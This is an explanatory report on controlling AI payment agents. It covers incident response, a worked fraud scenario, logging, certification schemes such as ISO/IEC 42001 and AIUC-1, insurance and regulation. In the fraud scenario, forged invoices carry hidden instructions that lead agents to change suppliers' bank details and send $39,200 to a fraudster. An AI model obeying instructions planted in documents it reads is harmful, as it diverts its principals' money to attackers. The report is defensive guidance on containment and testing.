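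### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

Companies can copy the incident plan in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which follows the third revision of SP 800-61 and adds tasks for AI systems. It covers attacks and failures, including models whose accuracy declines over time.

Its containment steps include disabling an agent's tools, returning to an earlier model, blocking malicious inputs and temporarily requiring human approval. The payments company could do all of these in an afternoon if its vendor still offers the earlier model. A company that rents its model can't carry out some of the recovery steps, such as retraining the model.

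CoSAI's framework also assigns roles for responding to incidents. When an organisation takes a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, an incident commander is accountable, legal staff advise and communications staff are kept informed. CoSAI invites organisations to adapt these roles. A finance department with no engineer on duty at dawn would need to have someone else take the model offline, because otherwise its agents would keep making payments until an engineer arrived.

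*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions at government bodies and critical infrastructure. The advice concerns attackers who use AI agents, but authorising people in advance to stop a system helps just as much when the agent belongs to the company.

### A fraud in the payment system

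At NIST's workshop, Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advised companies to prepare for incidents by listing every credential an agent can use, mapping its data, documenting how it fails and drawing up one decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the company can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

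The payments company decides that any clerk may stop all payments and disable the agents without asking anyone, but only the head of finance may restart them. A needless stop delays up to $20,000 of legitimate payments an hour, while stopping too late can lose the same amount every hour.

Suppose the company has its one-hour hold, hourly limit and short-lived tokens, but the supplier-records agent can still change bank details without approval. Legitimate payments run from 09:00 to 01:00. Overnight, a fraudster emails twelve invoices, each in a different supplier's name and with a hidden instruction to change the account number. The agents process one invoice every 15 minutes from 06:05 to 08:50 and queue a $4,900 payment for each.

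An alert goes off when more than three suppliers' bank details change within an hour. It goes off at 06:50, with the fourth change, but nobody reads it until 09:00. By then, the eight payments queued before 08:00 have gone to the bank:

8 × $4,900 = $39,200

Another four, worth $19,600, are still in the queue. The clerk on duty works through the plan:

1. At 09:00, the clerk holds the queue. This comes first because the payment system has already checked the tokens for the four queued orders, so revoking tokens now wouldn't stop them.
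2. At 09:02, the clerk disables all four agents. The authorisation server refuses to issue or exchange tokens, and any token the payment system would still accept expires within a minute. The clerk also disables the supplier-records agent's own account, since that agent can change bank details without a clerk's token.
3. At 09:05, the clerk phones the bank's fraud team on a number already on file, gives the reference numbers of the eight payments and asks for a recall. Every minute matters here, because the bank may be unable to recover money that the fraudster has withdrawn.
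4. From 09:20, staff copy the emails, the agents' messages and memory, the rejected requests and the supplier file to storage that no agent can write to. They do this before correcting anything, because restoring the old account numbers could overwrite the evidence. They also ask every vendor involved to keep its records.
5. At 10:00, staff phone the twelve suppliers on their old numbers. The suppliers learn that someone is using their names, and staff learn whether any of the changes was genuine. The company's lawyers check whether its bank, insurer or regulator requires a formal report.

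The emails show that the agents followed a fraudster's instructions, so this was a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. Staff still check whether the agents did anything beyond the instructions in the hidden lines.

The company lost all $39,200 in the two hours and ten minutes between the alert and the clerk's first step. If the alert had automatically held payments to recently changed accounts at 06:50, none of the forged payments would have gone out, because the first left at 07:05. The company makes only about twelve payments a day to new or changed accounts, so a false alarm would delay very little.

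#### Restarting the agents

Staff restore the twelve account numbers from a copy made before 06:05 and delete anything the agents stored from the forged invoices. Otherwise, a note such as "supplier has changed banks" could restart the fraud. From now on, the supplier-records agent only drafts changes for staff to enter.

Next, they replay each of the twelve emails several times in a copy of the system with a dummy bank, because one clean run proves little. They also send a forbidden change directly from the supplier-records agent's account. The system should reject it every time. Finally, they check that the alert, the log and the hold work, because restarting with a broken alert would leave the company worse off than before.

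The head of finance then signs a record of what happened, what has changed and which risks remain. If the agents restart at 17:00, they have missed eight hours of honest payments:

8 × $20,000 = $160,000

They can clear this backlog between 01:00 and 09:00 the next morning. The backlog from a longer stop would take more than one night to clear, so staff should release urgent payments by hand rather than rush the checks.

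### What to log, and who holds it

An international standard for AI logs is in preparation. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) clarified the scope of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The draft describes common capabilities for recording events in AI systems and includes requirements and guidance on an information model, which is an agreed structure for log entries. Vendors that followed it could describe the same event in compatible ways. The standard's current stage is unconfirmed, so the company should check ISO's catalogue before asking a vendor to comply.

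The company can specify its own fields in the meantime. The last column below applies when a vendor hosts the agents and the company runs its own mail server, authorisation server and payment system.

| Field | Use in the investigation | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each step, from synchronised clocks | Puts records from different systems in order | Both |
| Agent's identity and running copy | Shows which agent acted | Both |
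| Person and agents named in the token | Shows whose authority the agent used | The company |
| Reference of the email or request that started the task | Connects a payment to the forged invoice | The vendor; the company has the email itself |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Lets staff recreate the conditions | The vendor |
| Text the model read and produced, including memory | Reveals the hidden instruction and its effect | The vendor |
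| Every tool request, including rejected ones | Shows what the agent tried to do | The vendor; the company has those that reached its systems |
| Rule applied and its decision | Shows why a payment went through | The company |
| Old and new values of a changed record | Lets staff reverse the change | The company |
| Bank's reference number | Allows a recall | The company and the bank |

With this division, the company can prove that an agent changed an account and sent $4,900, but it needs the vendor's records to show which email caused the change. The vendor may delete those records after 30 days or refuse to share them because they reveal how its product works. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The payments company should ask for a continuous copy of its agents' logs, a promise to preserve records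 on request, and a deadline in hours for reporting incidents at the vendor.

According to Lebanon24's summary of its research, BeyondTrust found that coding agents asked to run almost ten commands for every user request. If payment agents behave similarly, 400 payments a day would produce about 4,000 tool requests. A company can easily store that many, but nobody will read them all, so software has to pick out the unusual ones.

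The model's text is the most sensitive part of the log, because it contains suppliers' account numbers and anything else in their emails. The company could restrict access to a few investigators, delete the text after 90 days and keep the other fields for as long as its accounting rules require. Deleting the text would make a fraud discovered after four months harder to explain. Before signing a contract, the company can process one test invoice and ask the vendor for every record of it. If the company can't use those records to trace the payment back to the email, it won't be able to explain a real fraud from the vendor's log either.

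## Showing an auditor or a customer that the controls work

Long before any fraud happens, the company's bank, insurer and auditors may ask how it controls its payment agents. The company can answer with its own test results or with a certificate from a conformity assessment, which is a check that a product or organisation meets a standard.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, within a stated scope. It doesn't certify that any particular agent is safe. AWS says its certificate covers its AI management process for a list of services, and warns customers that its certification doesn't extend to them.

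If the payments company applied, it would go through roughly these steps, which follow the order in DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, a compliance vendor's guide:

1. The company declares a scope. It could include the four payment agents, or only the chatbot that answers questions about invoices.
2. It assesses the risks to its own aims and the effects on other people. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the second part. A hold on payments to changed accounts protects the company, for example, but a small supplier who waits until Monday may be unable to pay its own staff.
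3. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out any of the 38 in the standard's annex.
4. It puts the controls in place, audits itself and has senior managers review the results.
5. An outside auditor examines the documents (stage 1) and then how the system works in practice (stage 2).
6. The auditor returns for surveillance audits, normally once a year, and the company has to recertify after three years.

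ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a certifier's description of its service, says that stage 2 covers how well the management system matches the AI systems in use. An auditor may therefore look at the payment agents, but mainly to check whether the company follows its own rules. If those rules require an attack test after every model update, the auditor might ask for the report on the March update. That report might show that three of 300 attacks succeeded and that the head of finance accepted the risk. The company could pass because it ran the test and a responsible person made a decision, even though a fraudster could still hijack its agents.

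Most of the confusion about certification comes from its declared scope. According to Atera, a software vendor, what an auditor tests depends on what the organisation included in that scope. Aguardic, another vendor, notes that "Our AI is ISO 42001 certified" can be technically true when the scope contains only one feature. Customers who add their own prompts, data sources or tools also take the product outside the vendor's scope. The payments company adds all three, so it should ask a certified vendor for the certificate and the statement of applicability, but not expect either to cover its own setup.

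Audit firms issue the certificates, not ISO. AWS, for example, received its certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited to issue it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for such certifiers to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises the standard's aim as making certifiers competent, consistent and reliable. The added rules should make it less likely that someone who has never examined an AI system will audit one, but the audit still covers management and doesn't test the agents themselves.

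### Schemes that examine agents or AI controls

Several private schemes cover agents more directly. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI, which uses the group's own AI Controls Matrix and lists results in the public STAR Registry. SOC 2 is a much older report on a service provider's general controls, under rules set by the American accountants' institute, AICPA. The organisation that wants the certificate or report normally pays for the assessment, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

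| Scheme | Who wrote it | What an outsider checks | Who approves the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How the organisation manages AI within its declared scope | National accreditation bodies |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with contributors from companies and universities | How agents respond to attacks; code, settings, logs and policies | AIUC |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Cloud Security Alliance | Nothing, though software can grade the applicant's answers | There is no auditor |
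| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Cloud Security Alliance | AI controls, usually as an addition to another audit | Depends on the audit it extends |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | General controls at a service provider | The accounting profession |

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas and covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Schellman (2026) explains that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and reports on it. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. Sensiba (2026), one of the few other accredited firms, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that certification could take five to ten weeks for organisations that already have AI governance in place.

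The scheme tests more of what the payments company cares about than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but the published results lack detail. UiPath, which sells automation software, announced that its products had gone through more than 2,000 scenarios but didn't say how many attacks succeeded. Even if none did, and testers divided 2,000 independent trials evenly among the three products it names, the true success rate against any one of them could still be as high as about 0.45%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A vendor that changes its model the day after a quarterly test could also sell an untested version for nearly three months.

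Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises further problems. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Vendors can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This reply holds only if AIUC bears a large share of those losses. If another insurer backed the policies and AIUC earned a commission,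 AIUC would have much less to lose from certifying agents too leniently.

The scheme's supporters are also not all independent of it. UiPath helped to write AIUC-1 and is certified under it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) contributed too, and since June 2026 it has let certified vendors display an AIUC-1 mark in its registry. People who build agents probably write more practical controls than others do, but a buyer shouldn't treat a contributor's endorsement as independent.

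AIUC-1 is nonetheless gaining ground in finance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the accountants' institute had joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A month later, BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The payments company might buy a similar product, so it may soon see the certificate in a sales presentation.

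#### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and registry

The AI Controls Matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Coalfire, a security firm. How much assurance a listing in the registry gives depends on its level. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that at Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls with no third-party audit. The provider can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if software accepts its answers. When the Cloud Security Alliance launched the badge for cloud services in 2025, members could resubmit their answers without limit, and non-members up to ten times. A provider might use the feedback to improve its controls or only to reword its answers.

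Level 2 requires an independent assessment and can extend a certificate the provider already holds for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) or AI management. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it, in November 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Even at Level 2, the buyer learns only that controls exist and that someone assessed them. This helps in comparing hosts but gives little evidence of whether an agent will follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

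#### Evidence of effect

None of these schemes appears to have published a comparison of incidents or losses at certified and uncertified vendors. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers, as cars have for crash tests. The analogy is a fair argument for independence, but crash testers choose which car to test, whereas under AIUC-1 the vendor chooses the agent. Crash testers also publish their results, which researchers can check against years of accidents. A car stays much the same after its test, but a vendor can replace a model overnight and fraudsters can change their attacks. Insurers record claims, so they may eventually collect the data needed to compare certified and uncertified vendors.

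### How voluntary documents become binding

Wallsten and Oh Lam expected NIST's voluntary advice to gain force through courts, buyers and insurers. Private schemes can too, most quickly through procurement, because a large customer only has to add a question to its purchasing form. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 is that buyers ask for it.

A contract makes such a request binding, but the vendor only has to do what the wording requires. A vendor could satisfy a clause that requires "AIUC-1 certification" by certifying a different agent. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so the two sides could disagree about which edition applies. The payments company should name the agent, the edition and the latest retest in the contract, and state what it can do if the certificate lapses, such as leave without a penalty.

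Some insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy from 1 January 2027 for cases in which an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The losses covered include misdirected transactions.

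Under that wording, a claim for the forged invoice might depend on whether a payment to a fraudster counts as "unsafe output", because in the company's original design no agent exceeded its permissions and no rule required approval for a $4,900 payment. The company should ask the insurer about this example before buying the policy. It also has to be able to prove what it writes on the application, since an insurer may refuse to pay if the company described a control that didn't exist.

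#### The European Union

Law is the most forceful route, but also the furthest from applying to payment agents. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't a listed use, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the four agents.

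An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't show compliance with them anyway. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard covers an organisation's practices, while the Act covers individual AI systems and product safety. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume it meets the matching legal duty.

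Those standards are late as well. The European standard on human oversight was still a draft in July 2026. ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned reference page and so a weak source, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the harmonised standards. A company with a high-risk system should check the Official Journal rather than a vendor's announcement.

#### The United States

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no customer can enforce it. It covers developers of the most capable models, so it gives the payments company no evidence about its own agents.

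States have gone further, with Illinois requiring audits from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 require independent AI auditors and a state registry, according to an assurance firm's founder quoted in Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026). He sells audits, so the company should read the laws themselves, especially the definitions that determine whether they cover users of agents or only developers.

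Regulators can also affect vendors by examining their customers. Twelve US states have tested a set of questions for examining how insurers use AI, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts that the questions will affect outside firms that work for those insurers. A vendor that serves insurers may therefore already have answers that the payments company can ask to see.

### An evidence file for the payment system

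The company can prepare for most of these requests with one file. Koch's seven-part rules already name a piece of evidence and an owner for each control. Koch adds that the evidence as a whole should let a third party work out later which rule applied, whether the check ran and who was responsible for the decision.

The file below makes five claims. The ten-minute limit and the sample of 59 are invented for this company.

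| Claim | Evidence | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can change a supplier's bank details | Forbidden requests sent from every agent's account; each change in the past year matched to the employee who entered it | An agent gets a new tool or permission |
| Without staff approval, agents pay at most $20,000 an hour in total and $5,000 a week to one supplier | Test orders around both limits, some sent simultaneously; totals recalculated from the bank's records | Someone changes the payment system |
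| Every payment rests on an employee's authority | 59 random payments traced from the bank's reference number to the token and the original request | A new quarter begins, or the authorisation server changes |
| The model that reads invoices is the one the company tested | Stored answers, with a random sample checked against a trusted copy | The host or the model changes, or the checks stop |
| Staff can stop all payments within ten minutes of an alert | Times from unannounced drills, including one before dawn | The rota or the alert changes |

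Some of the evidence should come from sources the agents can't alter. The second claim uses the bank's records because hourly totals calculated from the payment agent's own ledger wouldn't reveal an error in that ledger. The file includes the drill before dawn because, in the fraud described earlier, nobody read the 06:50 alert until 09:00.

If staff can trace all 59 payments sampled for the third claim, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its payments are untraceable. At 400 payments a day, there could still be nearly 20 untraceable payments daily.

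Auditors also distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that worked all year. A SOC 2 Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers how they operated over a period. The company should date every result and keep records of failures, with an explanation of each repair. If the limit check failed for an hour in June and the system held all payments, the record of that hour is better evidence than another successful test.

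A vendor's certificate adds little to the file, because all five claims depend on the company's own permissions, limits and staff. The company could seek AIUC-1 certification for its own system, since Sensiba says the scheme evaluates systems of agents as well as single ones. That might support the first three claims, if the auditor's scope included the payment system. But none of the schemes described here supports the following claims:

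- the host used the intended model for each of the company's invoices;
- a new attack, written for this system, will succeed less often than a stated rate;
- the agents lose less money to fraud and mistakes than the clerks they replaced.

The company can collect some evidence for the first with its own checks. Showing that known attacks fail doesn't prove the second, no matter how many are tried. For the third, the company needs loss records from before it started using agents, which it can't recreate later.

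### Whether to certify early

Early certification is useful because it requires an applicant to list its agents, give each control an owner and let outsiders attack the product. It also gives buyers one report, so they don't each have to write a questionnaire. Zeltser, who has followed security certifications since before SOC 2, expects a new one to gain credibility only as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask, which can't happen if everyone waits for a perfect scheme.

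The objection that a certificate for immature controls gives false assurance is strongest where buyers use the certificate to replace their own tests. Suppose 20 of 100 agent products have a serious weakness. A buyer's own test finds 80% of these products, so four get through. If a certifier finds only half, a buyer who relies on the certificate alone lets ten through. A buyer who uses both lets two through, provided the tests miss weaknesses independently. If both tests use the same public collection of attacks, the number will be closer to four.

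The figures are invented, but they show that a mediocre certificate helps a buyer who keeps testing and harms one who stops. Buyers with small security teams are the most tempted to stop testing, and they also most need a certificate they can trust.

An AIUC-1 certificate is probably worth getting now for a vendor with hundreds of customers, as long as the vendor publishes the scope and the number of successful attacks. The payments company has one internal system and would learn more by spending the same money on testers and drills. If a customer or an insurer later insists on a certificate, the company can give the auditor its evidence file and will pay mainly for a second set of attacks and an outsider's signature.
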